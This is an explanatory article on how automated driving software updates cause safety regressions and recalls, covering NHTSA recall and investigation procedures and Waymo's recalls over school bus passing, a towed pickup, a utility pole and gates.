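# Safety regressions and recalls caused by automated driving software updates

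## How automated driving software is updated, recalled and investigated

Makers of automated cars often update the cars' software wirelessly, in some fleets every few weeks. Each new release can change how the car behaves on the road. Most releases cause no public trouble, but some have introduced failures in situations that the previous release handled well. Some older weaknesses have surfaced only after a fleet had driven many miles or moved onto a new type of road. When a failure poses an unreasonable risk to safety, US law requires the manufacturer to declare a recall, even if engineers have already corrected the software in every car. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has filed a series of such recalls since 2024. Tesla and Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, have filed others. All these recalls bear on how much of the safety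 evidence from one release still holds for the next, which companies and regulators must judge at every update.

### Who is driving

Driver assistance steers, brakes and accelerates, but the human supervising it remains the driver. An automated driving system (ADS) does all the driving within set conditions, and the people in the car are passengers. Tesla's Full Self-Driving in customer-owned cars is driver assistance, despite its name. A Waymo taxi with nobody in the front seat runs on an ADS.

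The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for vehicle defects, defines levels of driving automation in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), an order on crash reporting that uses a scale from the engineering society SAE. At Level 2, the car can steer and control its speed at the same time, but the human "must remain fully and continuously engaged in the driving task". The automated driving system (ADS) category covers Levels 3 to 5. At Level 3, a human must be ready to take over on request, while Levels 4 and 5 don't require this. A test car with a company employee behind the wheel still counts as an ADS car, because the definition depends on what the system can do, or what its makers intend the finished product to do.

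A Level 4 system works only in its operating domain, meaning the places, road types, speeds and weather for which the company or a regulator has approved it. Widening that domain can matter as much as changing the driving software.

A bad release also shows up differently in the two kinds of system. With driver assistance, unlike in a driverless car, an attentive human can brake or steer before an error becomes a crash, so a worse release may first lead to more frequent takeovers, which engineers call disengagements.

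### How one car drives, and where an update can reach

Suppose a driverless taxi comes up behind a delivery van that has stopped in its lane.

The car first has to detect the van. Its software uses data from cameras, and on most driverless taxis also from radar and laser sensors, to list the type, position and speed of each object. An update can retrain this software or change how strong a signal must be to count as an object. A setting that stops the car braking for steam from a manhole may also make it brake later for a grey trailer in fog.

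In the next step, prediction, the software estimates where each object will probably be over the next few seconds. For example, the van may stay put or pull out, and a cyclist beside it may swerve. NHTSA's *ADS Software Error May Cause Crash* (2024), a letter acknowledging a Waymo recall, concerns a prediction fault that could make the software misjudge the movement of a towed vehicle.

The planner then compares possible paths and speeds, such as waiting or crossing the center line to pass. It penalizes each option for coming close to other road users, bending a traffic rule, or holding up the vehicles behind. An update can change the weights of these penalties, and a small change can make the car pass where it would previously have waited.

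Automated driving software uses a stored map of lanes, signals, speed limits and places to avoid. A company can change the map, or the limits on where and when cars may run, without changing the rest of the software. Waymo did this in a 2026 recall over flooded roads. The interim remedy combined new maps with tighter weather limits while engineers worked on a permanent one, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

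If the planner finds no path that it rates as good enough, the car can request help from remote assistance workers, who answer its questions while the ADS still does the driving. For example, a worker may look at the camera images and confirm that a van is parked and that the car may go around it. An update can change when the car requests help, what the worker sees, and how much weight the software gives the answer. It can also change what the car does after a fault or a crash, when it tries to reach a minimal risk condition, a safe state such as being stopped at the roadside.

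Because each step feeds the next, a change to one can cause a failure in another. Engineers may have tuned the planner to the typical output of an old predictor, so a new predictor that scores better on average can still lead the unchanged planner to make a bad choice. Some newer systems use a single neural network for several of these steps, which makes it even harder to confine a change to one of them.

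### From development to the fleet

A release starts as changed code, a retrained network or both. Engineers run it in simulation, using recorded drives and invented scenes, and compare its behavior with that of the current release. In replayed drives, other road users don't react to the new software. Tests on closed tracks and on public roads, with a trained person behind the wheel, partly make up for this. The company then deploys the release in stages, starting with a few cars and expanding to the rest if nothing goes wrong. During field monitoring, staff and software check public complaints and search the fleet's logs for contacts, hard braking and traffic violations. If they find a fault that cannot wait for the next release, engineers send out a hotfix, an early update that corrects only that fault.

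Staged deployment catches common failures far better than rare ones. If a fault occurs once per million miles and the first stage covers 100,000 miles, the chance of seeing it at all in that stage is about 10 percent. The other 90 percent of the time, the fault goes undetected and the release goes to the whole fleet.

Companies set these stages themselves. NHTSA does not approve releases before they reach the road; its power lies mainly in acting on defects afterwards.

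### What a recall means for software

A recall is legally a manufacturer's formal notice to NHTSA of a safety defect, together with a free remedy, and it need not involve a trip to the workshop. In an enforcement bulletin, NHTSA (2016) took the view that software and later updates to it are "motor vehicle equipment", which puts them under the same defect law as brakes and steering columns. The bulletin is not legally binding, but the recalls of the following decade are consistent with it. A defect requires a recall when it poses an unreasonable risk, judged by the harm that would follow if it were not fixed. Where engineers know the cause of a software hazard, NHTSA considers the defect to exist even if no car has yet failed on the road.

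In October 2021, NHTSA wrote to Tesla that a manufacturer whose over-the-air update mitigates a safety defect must also file a recall notice on time. The Los Angeles Times quoted the letter in *U.S. asks Tesla why it failed to file recall notices* (2021).

Waymo owns its robotaxis, so it has no customers to notify or dealers to supply, and it can finish a recall repair before the public hears of the problem. In the towed-vehicle recall, NHTSA recorded that Waymo had repaired all 444 affected systems by January 12, 2024, and reported the defect on February 13. The timing rule allows this. NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020), the regulation known as Part 573, requires a manufacturer to report within five working days of determining that a defect is related to safety, and neither finding nor fixing a bug starts the five days. However, NHTSA's public guide, *Risk-Based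 Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020), counts from the day the company "knew or should have known", which limits how long a company can put off the decision.

The company then files a Part 573 report. It must identify the affected vehicles or software, explain how the company determined which were affected, and give their number and the estimated share that have the defect. It must also describe the defect, its risk and the remedy, and give a dated chronology of the events that led to the recall decision. These chronologies are often the best public evidence of when a fault began and how the company noticed it, but they are the company's own account. NHTSA's recall specialists review the reports for completeness and request any missing information before publishing them, but publication does not mean that the agency has tested the company's diagnosis.

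Recall rules may loosen a little. According to 网通社's *美国NHTSA推进车辆召回机制改革，将OTA升级作为提升修复率核心路径* (2026), a Chinese trade-news report on an NHTSA summit that November, agency head Jonathan Morrison said NHTSA supervises over-the-air recalls like any others and is looking for more flexible ways to notify owners. Participants also discussed how such recalls should work for automated vehicles, and the agency took public comments until December 5.

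### How NHTSA investigates

Most recalls begin without a formal investigation. In 2019 NHTSA oversaw 966 recalls and needed only 88 formal investigations, since manufacturers often act once agency staff raise a concern. When the agency does open a case, it follows a fixed order:

1. A preliminary evaluation. Investigators send the company a letter that demands documents, data and details of known incidents, and judge whether the evidence points to an unreasonable risk.
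2. An engineering analysis, if they need more. This can include the agency's own tests and questions to competitors.
3. A recall. Usually the company files one while the case is open. If it does not, NHTSA can send a recall request letter, then make a formal finding and order a recall, and the Justice Department can go to court.
4. A recall query, if there is reason to doubt the recall. Here investigators examine whether the remedy was adequate and whether the company notified owners properly.

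NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, on Waymo cars that hit gates and chains, shows the usual route to a recall. Its chronology begins with a preliminary evaluation in May 2024, and the recall followed in 2025. The recall query is important for automated driving because it is the only step meant to check whether a fix worked.

These procedures are slow compared with software updates. NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* gives target times of eight months for a preliminary evaluation, eight for a recall query and 18 for an engineering analysis. A fleet updated monthly would receive eight releases during a preliminary evaluation that finished on time, so investigators can end up studying software that no car still runs.

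The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate federal agency, investigates selected crashes and incidents to determine their probable cause and issue safety recommendations. It cannot order a recall.

### The crash reports

Companies must also report crashes under the standing general order, whether or not they suspect a defect. NHTSA requires a report within five calendar days if someone dies or goes to hospital, if a vehicle strikes a pedestrian, cyclist or other unprotected road user, or if an air bag deploys. For an ADS, a towed vehicle also triggers the five-day report. The duty applies if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. ADS companies must also report lesser crashes monthly, generally those with more than $1,000 of damage or in which their car was the striking vehicle. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities*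 (2026) estimates about 5,400 ADS reports and 3,700 driver-assistance reports a year. In that notice, NHTSA kept the order unchanged and mentioned plans to turn it into a regulation.

The reports alert investigators but are poorly suited to comparing software releases. Companies do not have to report a car that runs a red light without a crash. They may also ask NHTSA to keep confidential the software version, the narrative, and whether the car was inside its operating domain. The order does not require companies to report total mileage, and NHTSA declined to add that requirement in the 2026 notice, calling the program an "early-warning mechanism". The public files therefore often lack both the software version and the mileage needed to compare crash rates between releases.

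### Four origins of failure

A failure that follows an update need not come from the update. The cases fall into four groups by origin.

- A regression is a failure that a new release introduces in a situation the earlier release handled. Invented example: after an update, cars that always waited for cyclists start to turn across their path.
- A latent fault is a weakness already present in earlier releases that shows only when enough miles or an unusual situation expose it. Invented example: in three years no car in the fleet meets a horse-drawn carriage at night, and the first that does fails to slow down.
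- A new-domain fault appears when a company lets the system onto new roads, speeds, weather or cities. Invented example: a car with a spotless record in Phoenix stops dead on its first ferry ramp in Seattle.
- An incomplete fix is a remedy after which the same kind of failure happens again, from the same or another cause. Invented example: an update stops cars from blocking a fire station's driveway, and a month later a car blocks a different one.

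A failure is a regression if the old release handles the same situation correctly, and a latent fault if the old release fails too. A company can test this in simulation with its own logs, but outsiders mostly cannot. The company may well launch a release and enter a new city in the same month, which makes the cause of a failure even harder to identify.

The origin of a fault also determines how the earlier evidence fell short. With a regression, the miles driven on the old release may have described that release accurately but not its successor. With a latent fault, those miles made both releases look safer than they were. With a new-domain fault, the old record remains valid for the old roads. With an incomplete fix, the tests of the fix were too narrow.

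A recall does not by itself show which of these happened, or whether an update caused the fault. The courts have held, and NHTSA repeats, that a defect finding "does not require an engineering explanation or root cause" and may rest on the performance record alone. The report form has a space for the cause, but in the gates recall NHTSA published that space with only the letters "NR". The range of software a recall covers may not show when the fault began either. The towed-vehicle recall covered software "released prior to December 20, 2023", in NHTSA's words, which indicates when the fault ended but not when it began. The fault could have been as old as the system or have appeared only a few weeks before that date. Waymo's school bus recall of December 2025 is more useful on this point because the company's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), identifies the release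 in which the fault first appeared.

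## Waymo's school bus recall, a fault that began with one software release

American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop arm, a hinged stop sign that swings out from the driver's side while children get on or off. Texas law requires other drivers to stop for these signals and stay stopped. In the fall of 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly slowed or stopped for a school bus, then drove past it while the stop arm was still out.

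Waymo recalled the software that December, under the number 25E084. In the Part 573 report that NHTSA published, the company reported 3,067 affected vehicles and estimated that all of them had the defect. It linked 12 citations to the fault and knew of no collisions. It traced the fault to its driverless release of August 20, 2025.

### How two working parts failed together

The fault depended on both an existing feature and a change in the August release. The existing feature keeps a Waymo car from blocking what the company calls priority vehicles, including city buses and school buses. If the car is blocking one, it moves on. The change altered how the car predicts what other road users intend to do.

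In a bad encounter, according to Waymo's description, events ran in this order:

1. The car came up to a school bus with its signals on and slowed or stopped, as it should.
2. The prediction software estimated what the bus, or another priority vehicle nearby, was about to do.
3. From that estimate the ADS worked out whether the car was in the way. After the August release, the answer was sometimes a mistaken yes.
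4. The yielding feature then called for the car to drive on and clear the path.
5. The car now had one reason to stay (the bus was loading) and one reason to go (it seemed to be blocking somebody). The software ranked going above staying, and the car passed the bus.

Waymo has not published the numbers behind these steps, but an invented example shows how a better predictor can cause the problem. Suppose the yielding feature acts whenever the predicted chance that a bus is about to pull out exceeds 50 percent. The old predictor is slow to recognize departing buses and gives nearly every loading bus about 10 percent, so the feature stays off. Engineers then train a predictor that recognizes departing buses sooner and makes fewer errors overall, but it gives a few loading buses, perhaps ones with their wheels turned toward the lane, a 60 percent chance. The feature switches on and the car leaves.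 Testing the predictor and the yielding feature separately would not have revealed the problem, because the predictor had improved overall and the feature worked as designed.

The faulty ranking probably existed before August. Waymo wrote that the yielding features "had previously been present" and that the behavior appeared only with the new release, which suggests that the old predictor seldom or never produced the conflict in which the ranking mattered. The update was a regression in how the cars behaved on the road, since cars on the earlier release had handled the same encounters. But more miles with the old predictor were unlikely to expose the faulty ranking.

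Waymo's remedy fits this reading. The company changed the software so that the car no longer prioritizes clearing the way over staying stopped for a bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo did not describe returning to the old prediction method. Changing the priority is the sounder choice because the car should stay stopped even if a future predictor makes the same mistake. However, the change does not help if the car fails to recognize the bus's signals.

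Testing may also have missed the fault because most schools were closed in June and July, so any road tests of the August release in those months would have included few school buses. Waymo has not said whether this played a part or described the tests the release passed.

### From release to recall

Most of the dates below come from Waymo's own chronology. The exception is October 17, when NHTSA opened its investigation.

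| Date (2025) | Event | Days since release |
|---|---|---|
| August 20 | Date of the driverless release | 0 |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys it broadly | about 26 |
| September 22 | First known event | 33 |
| September 25 | First citation that Waymo links to the fault | 36 |
| October 17 | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation | 58 |
| October 30 | Waymo decides on a hotfix | 71 |
| November 5 | First cars receive the hotfix | 77 |
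| November 17 | Last cars receive it | 89 |
| December 2 | Waymo decides on a recall | 104 |
| December 10 | Date of the Part 573 report | 112 |

Waymo decided on a hotfix 38 days after the first known event, the longest delay in the sequence that followed it. Its field monitoring had picked up that event on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on before the stop arm retracted. Nobody issued a citation, and Waymo only later determined that the event was the first of a series. Engineers found the yielding fault in October while analyzing why Waymo cars were passing extended stop arms more often than before. A single odd event is weak evidence of a fault in a fleet that covers about two million miles a week, the pace NHTSA gave that fall. No crash followed, so crash statistics would not have revealed the fault.

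The hotfix reached the first cars six days after the decision, and Waymo took another 12 days to install it everywhere. A staged rollout is sensible for a quickly written change, since the hotfix could have introduced a regression of its own. But it left the old fault in some cars until November 17, eight weeks after the first event.

On November 5, the day the rollout began, Waymo wrote to the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD), which runs the city's public schools, that software updates were in place. The district's lawyers replied on November 20 with a letter titled *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). They counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo's November 5 message. In one, a Waymo car drove past a stopped bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while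 the student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the streets from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it could guarantee that they would obey the law.

Those five incidents all occurred during the rollout of the fix, since the district's videos ran from August 19 to November 14, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. Some press coverage, including TechCrunch's *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*, placed them after the fix was complete. Because an offending car may not have received the hotfix yet, the incidents are weak evidence against the remedy itself, and better evidence came in December.

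Waymo decided on the recall on December 2, 15 days after the last car had its fix. On November 24 Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, emailed the company about the district's letter. She asked whether "an appropriate software fix" had been "implemented or developed" and whether Waymo would file a recall for it (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Every car had been running the fix for a week by then. The email may not have prompted the recall decision eight days later, since by Waymo's account its Field Safety Committee had begun to analyze the comparative risk on October 30. The recall report is dated December 10, six working days after the decision. The regulation allows five, if December 2 counts as the day on which Waymo determined that the defect was related to safety.

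### What the bus cameras recorded

Outsiders found the problem separately, starting with a video from Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the October evaluation, is based on a media report of an incident on September 22. A Waymo car with no safety operator aboard came out of a side street on the right of a stopped school bus and stopped. It then steered around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and drove away down the bus's left side past the stop arm. NHTSA thought it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened, given the fleet's mileage.

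Waymo's "first known event" happened on the same date, but Waymo described a car that slowed to 5 mph, while NHTSA described one that stopped and then drove around the bus. These may be two accounts of one incident or two incidents on one day. According to TechCrunch, Waymo also gave the press a different explanation for the Atlanta video, saying that the bus was partly blocking a driveway and that the car could not detect the bus's signals from there. If so, the Atlanta car had a perception problem, and the new ranking in the November hotfix would not necessarily have prevented the incident.

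The Atlanta video prompted Austin's school police to check their own recordings. None of the district's bus drivers had reported a Waymo car, Assistant Chief Travis Pickford said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The district had installed stop-arm cameras on all its buses in 2016, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, and had been mailing tickets to Waymo as it would to any other owner. The district therefore already had the evidence, but staff had not looked at the Waymo passes as a group.

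The published counts look contradictory until one sees what went into each.

| Who counted | Period | Count | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | September 25 to November 14, 2025 | 12 | Citations that the company links to the yielding fault |
| Austin ISD | August 19 to November 14, 2025 | 19 | Illegal passes on bus video, whatever the cause |
| Austin ISD | August 19, 2025 to mid-January 2026 | 24 | The same, two months later |
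| Atlanta Public Schools | May 2025 to January 2026 | 9 | Violations that the district recorded |

The Austin period begins a day before the date of the August release and about four weeks before Waymo deployed it broadly, so any pass in those first weeks probably had another cause. Education Week (2026) reported nine violations in Atlanta "since May 2025", three months before the release, and any that came before it probably had another cause too. The Truth About Cars' *Waymo Issues Recall Over Software Allowing For Illegal Maneuvers* gave an earlier Atlanta figure of at least six in December.

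Waymo's count of 12 citations also depends on what the company identified as the defect. The recall describes cars that were "stopped or stopping" and then set off again. But NewsNation described videos in which Waymo cars did not stop at all, and FOX 7 saw several that kept accelerating past buses as students got on and off. Those cars clearly broke the law, but they don't fit the defect in the recall. Austin counted 19 passes, so at least seven are missing from Waymo's count, and more if some of the 12 citations came from other cities. The filing gives no reason for leaving them out.

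Citations undercount the events that Waymo linked to the fault, since the first known event led to no citation. The fault caused Waymo vehicles to pass school buses at least 13 times, and any passes in a town without cameras on its buses would not have been counted.

Incidents continued after every car had received the hotfix. On December 1, a Waymo car passed an Austin bus that had been stopped with its red lights flashing for almost a minute, according to a district official's account in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists four more incidents, on December 11, 13 and 19 and January 12. These five and the original 19 make up the 24 that the district confirmed in January, according to Ekbatani (2026), in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue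 to Illegally Pass School Buses*. A photograph in that article shows Waymo testing its software on the district's buses in December. Federal investigators have since cited incidents on January 14 and March 25.

Austin recorded about 1.5 passes a week before the hotfix. Between November 17 and January 14, a little over eight weeks, it recorded six, or about 0.7 a week. School holidays took up perhaps three of those weeks, which would put the rate at about 1.1 per week of school. With numbers this small, the drop could be a real improvement or chance. These rates also don't account for any change in how many Waymo cars were driving in Austin.

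When Waymo announced the recall on December 5, it declined to suspend service near schools and argued that the November update had made its cars better than human drivers in these encounters, as reported in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. Human drivers often pass school buses illegally, and Waymo accounted for around 0.3 percent of the more than 6,700 school bus citations that Austin ISD mailed that fall.

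Pickford countered that about 98 percent of the drivers who received a stop-arm ticket in the first semester did not receive a second, while Waymo kept receiving them, he told FOX 7. The comparison is relevant to software because every car on a release shares its faults, and a ticket changes nothing until engineers change the code. It is still harsh to count a whole fleet as one driver, since no single human covers that many miles. To support its claim, Waymo would need the rate of passes per bus encounter for both its cars and human drivers, and its recall report contains neither.

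Waymo also argued in that report that the risk was limited because the sensors and software that detect pedestrians kept working normally while a car drove past a bus. That is a fair reason to expect fewer injuries than from distracted human drivers. However, the stop law protects children whom a driver cannot see yet, such as one about to step out from in front of the bus, and the bus also blocks the view of sensors on a passing car.

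### The remote assistant's answer

The National Transportation Safety Board, which began investigating in January 2026, gives the best account of a Waymo vehicle passing a school bus after the fix. Its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes the incident of January 12.

At about 7:55 that morning an Austin school bus stopped to pick up students on East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two lanes each way. Its red lights were flashing and both its stop arms were out. A Waymo car with nobody inside, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers then went past the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, another human driver passed. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".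 The Waymo car drove on past the stop arms, and the driver behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus, and none hit anyone.

A Waymo car stopped for a school bus and then left too soon, which to a bystander would have looked just like the fault in the recall. This time, though, the car left because a person gave it a wrong answer, and nothing in the account suggests that the yielding feature was involved. Changing how the car ranks its reasons for moving could not have prevented the error.

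The software was also at fault. It needed the assistant's help to interpret a bus with flashing lights and two extended stop arms, which it should have recognized on its own in clear weather and daylight. It then let the car proceed on one wrong answer while the stop arms were still out. A stricter design could have required the car to wait until its own cameras no longer detected a stop arm. The NTSB has not said why the assistant gave that answer or what the video feed showed them.

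It is also unclear whether this weakness was new. Besides changing the ranking, the November release made "other enhancements" to behavior around stopped school buses, which Waymo did not specify. If one of them made cars stop and ask remote assistants more often, the hotfix would have moved some decisions from the planner to people who could get them wrong. If cars had always asked this often, the weakness was latent before the release. NTSB investigators could find out by comparing remote-assistance logs from before and after November.

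NTSB later added the March 25 pass to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. Phil Koopman, an engineer who writes about the safety of automated vehicles, expected the final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation began, which means 2027 or early 2028 (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*). NTSB was still investigating in November 2026.

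### The recall query

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA closed its evaluation from the previous October and opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to look again at the remedy. The query covers nearly three quarters of the cars Waymo owns, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

NHTSA identified "a large number of reported incidents", most of them after November 17, 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). That article draws on the document that opened the investigation. The agency lists eight citations from the Austin district but keeps its incident total confidential. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Claims Journal, reports that NHTSA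 will now assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

A majority of the incidents came after the November update, so the update did not end the problem, but it may still have made incidents less frequent. The fault was on the road for about eight weeks before Waymo finished the repair, while nearly a year passed between the repair and the query. If NHTSA had counted, for example, 20 incidents during those eight weeks and 25 over the 30 or so school weeks that followed, most would have come after the repair, yet the weekly rate would have fallen by two thirds. Without the totals and their dates, outsiders cannot tell whether the repair reduced the rate or achieved nothing.

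NHTSA may also have been counting more kinds of behavior than Waymo recalled. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a list of questions sent to Waymo on December 3, defines relevant incidents to include any pass while the stop arm is extended or while the bus is preparing to load or finishing. These passes count whether the car never noticed the bus or acted on a wrong answer from a remote assistant in Michigan.

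Waymo replied to the query that it had made "significant improvements to vehicle behavior around school buses" and had "received no citations since March". The claim about citations rests on the company's word, but it is specific enough to compare with earlier incidents. The last Austin incident with a public date was also in March, on the 25th. Austin's schools were open for about 20 weeks between then and early November. At the previous fall's rate of 1.5 passes a week, about 30 would be expected in that time in Austin alone. If the district kept ticketing as before and sent Waymo no citations, the behavior of Waymo's cars had changed.

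Even then, the recall would look incomplete. Incidents continued for four months after the November remedy, so whatever ended the citations presumably came later, in a release or a change to remote assistance that the recall does not cover. The statement also concerns only citations, so it gives no information about places where no camera or police officer was watching.

The recall query is meant to determine whether the remedy failed. If NHTSA finds that it did, the agency can press for a new or wider recall. Its eight-month target for an answer falls around July 2027.

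### What each record could capture

Only Waymo could have traced the fault to the August release. No school district or federal agency had each car's software history or a monitoring system that could detect a rise in how often the cars passed stopped school buses. The weakness of the company's account is that the recall report covered only the incidents that matched the yielding fault its engineers had found, which left the others out of the public explanation. The report's last citation dates from November 14, so it could not show whether the fix had worked.

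Austin's school bus cameras recorded Waymo cars passing stopped buses whether the cause was a bad prediction, an undetected signal or a remote assistant's mistake. They kept recording after Waymo had closed its count, and so provided the first public evidence that the remedy was not enough. But video doesn't show which release a car was running or why it moved. The school district relied on the footage alone when it concluded in November that Waymo's updates were "not working as intended", and some of the cars may not yet have received them.

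The NTSB obtained the text of the question the car sent and the answer it received, which were in neither the recall report nor the district's videos. This single exchange is enough to establish that there was a second cause, but not how common that cause was.

NHTSA has asked for most of the data needed to link these records. In December 2025 it requested the software version running in each incident, the time of any request for remote assistance, and a dated list of every relevant design change since March 2020. It also asked how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, but only as a running total. Without a count for each release, the agency could not calculate how often cars passed a stopped bus before August, during the fault and after the fix.

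## Waymo's recalls over a towed truck, a utility pole and gates

Waymo recalled its driving software three times between February 2024 and May 2025, after cars hit a pickup truck under tow, a utility pole, and a series of gates and chains. For these recalls, Waymo named only the release that fixed each problem and counted all earlier software as affected, whereas in NHTSA's published school bus report, the company named the release in which the failure first appeared.

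| | Towed truck | Utility pole | Gates and chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall number | 24E-013 | 24E-049 | 25E-034 |
| Vehicles | 444 | 672 | 1,212 |
| Collisions listed | 2, minutes apart | 1 | 16, over two years |
| Start of affected software | March 17, 2022 | March 17, 2022 | March 17, 2022 |
| Release with the fix | December 20, 2023 | May 29, 2024 | November 7, 2024 |
| Last car updated | January 12, 2024 | June 6, 2024 | December 26, 2024 |
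| Recall filed | February 2024 | June 2024 | May 2025 |

### What "software before" a release means

Taken literally, these dates mean that each weakness had been in every release since March 2022. All three would then be latent faults.

The start date is weak evidence for that. Waymo gave the same date in two later recalls, one over flooded roads (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026) and one over freeway construction zones (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). Five unrelated faults are unlikely to have entered the software on one day. The date more likely marks the start of the driverless fleet that these recalls cover. In March 2022 Waymo's co-chief executive, Mawakana (2022), announced that the company was ready to drive in San Francisco with nobody behind the wheel. Employee rides in Jaguar I-PACEs began there the same month, according to Waymo's *Taking our next step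 in the City by the Bay* (2022).

NHTSA's reporting rule allows the company to list every release before the fix, so the company does not have to search for the first faulty one.

Calling these faults latent is therefore an inference, and it is much stronger for the gates than for the towed truck or the pole. Waymo cars hit gates and chains from December 2022 to December 2024, so that weakness lasted through many releases. The collisions with the towed truck and the pole each happened on a single day, so a recent update could have introduced either fault. In its filings, Waymo does not mention replaying the encounters on older releases.

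### Two cars and one tow truck

On December 11, 2023, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards through Phoenix. The truck was going straight in the center turn lane, and the pickup stuck out at an angle into the travel lane on the right. A Waymo car coming up behind in that lane hit the pickup with its front left side. The tow truck did not stop, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither car had riders, both contacts were at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt.

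The odd angle came from the pickup's wheels. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes a towed vehicle whose rearmost axle had "a significant steer angle". When a tow truck pulls a pickup backwards, the pickup's front wheels, which steer, are at the back. If they are turned, they push the pickup to one side, and it never lines up behind the tow truck. Waymo's blog post *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the wrong prediction to this "persistent orientation mismatch".

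Waymo has not said what motion its software predicted, but a hypothetical example shows how the prediction could go wrong. A tow truck is pulling a pickup at 30 mph, and the pickup points 10 degrees away from its direction of travel. An ordinary vehicle driving at that speed and angle to the lane would move sideways at about 7.6 feet per second and cross a 12-foot lane in under two seconds. Software that relied on the pickup's angle would predict that it was about to leave the lane, so the planner would be unlikely to brake. The towed pickup would stay in the lane, and a second later the software would make the same mistake again.

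The second car hit the pickup because it ran the same software and met nearly the same scene. If one human driver in 50 would misjudge that pickup, and drivers' errors were independent, two in a row would do so only one time in 2,500. Two copies of one program don't err independently, so once the first car had failed, any Waymo car that approached in the same way was likely to hit the pickup too. The filing mentions no warning from the first car that could have changed how the second one drove.

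The 444 cars gathered miles far faster than one car could, but they all had the same weaknesses. Waymo estimated in each of the three filings that 100 percent of the listed vehicles had the defect. Because the cars shared the same fault, the two Phoenix collisions with one towed truck were not independent, and counting them separately would overstate how often cars meet such a tow. Waymo had driven more than 10 million miles without a human driver by February 2024, and it called the situation "exceptionally rare".

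A fix can also spread quickly when every car runs the same software. Waymo began sending out an expedited update nine days after the collisions, and the rollout took just over three weeks. The company told NHTSA about the crashes on December 15 and discussed them with the agency four more times before Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall in February.

The update may have corrected only one case of a wider weakness in handling towed objects. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24016-1* (2024), a letter to Waymo, lists a video of a Waymo car repeatedly leaving its lane as it followed a towed tree in Phoenix on May 13, 2024, four months after the last car had received the fix. In a further letter, *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024), NHTSA asked how the ADS accounts for normally stationary things that it detects as moving, such as objects on a trailer. The video does not show that the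 remedy failed, because the car was following a tree rather than an angled pickup and no collision was reported.

### The pole in the alley

On May 21, 2024, an empty Waymo car in Phoenix was driving through an alley to pick up a passenger. Wooden poles lined both sides of the alley, level with the road instead of on a curb, and yellow stripes marked the path between them (Wessling, 2024, *Waymo updates software after robotaxi drives into telephone pole*). As the car pulled over, it hit one of the poles at 8 mph. The crash damaged the car but injured nobody.

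In Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), the company listed four conditions that all had to be true for such a collision:

1. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard road edge between the pole and the surface on which the car could drive. On most streets a curb provides such an edge.
2. The perception software gave the pole a "low damage score". Waymo did not define the term, but it appears to be an estimate of how much harm a collision with the object would do. A car needs some estimate of this kind because it should drive over a plastic bag and never into a wall.
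3. The pole was in the car's intended path, for example because the car was pulling over beside it.
4. Nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer clear. A parked car or a trash bin might have kept it away from the pole as well.

Ordinary driving down the alley would not have revealed the low score. A car that stays between the yellow stripes never heads for a pole, so to an engineer watching, it seems to be avoiding them. On a street with curbs, the mapped edge keeps the car away regardless of the pole's score. The score matters only when the car has a reason to leave the middle of the alley and nothing else stops it.

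A hypothetical example shows how rarely such a fault might appear. Suppose the software underrates every pole, one pole in 200 has no mapped edge, the car's path leads into such a pole on one pass in 5,000, and half of those poles have nothing else beside them. If these conditions were independent, the car would hit a pole once in two million passes. But they tend to occur together, since a pickup in an alley brings the car close to poles that have no curb. The number of times the fleet had pulled over in alleys would therefore have been better evidence of safety than its total mileage. If the company started picking up more riders in alleys, the risk would grow without any change to the software.

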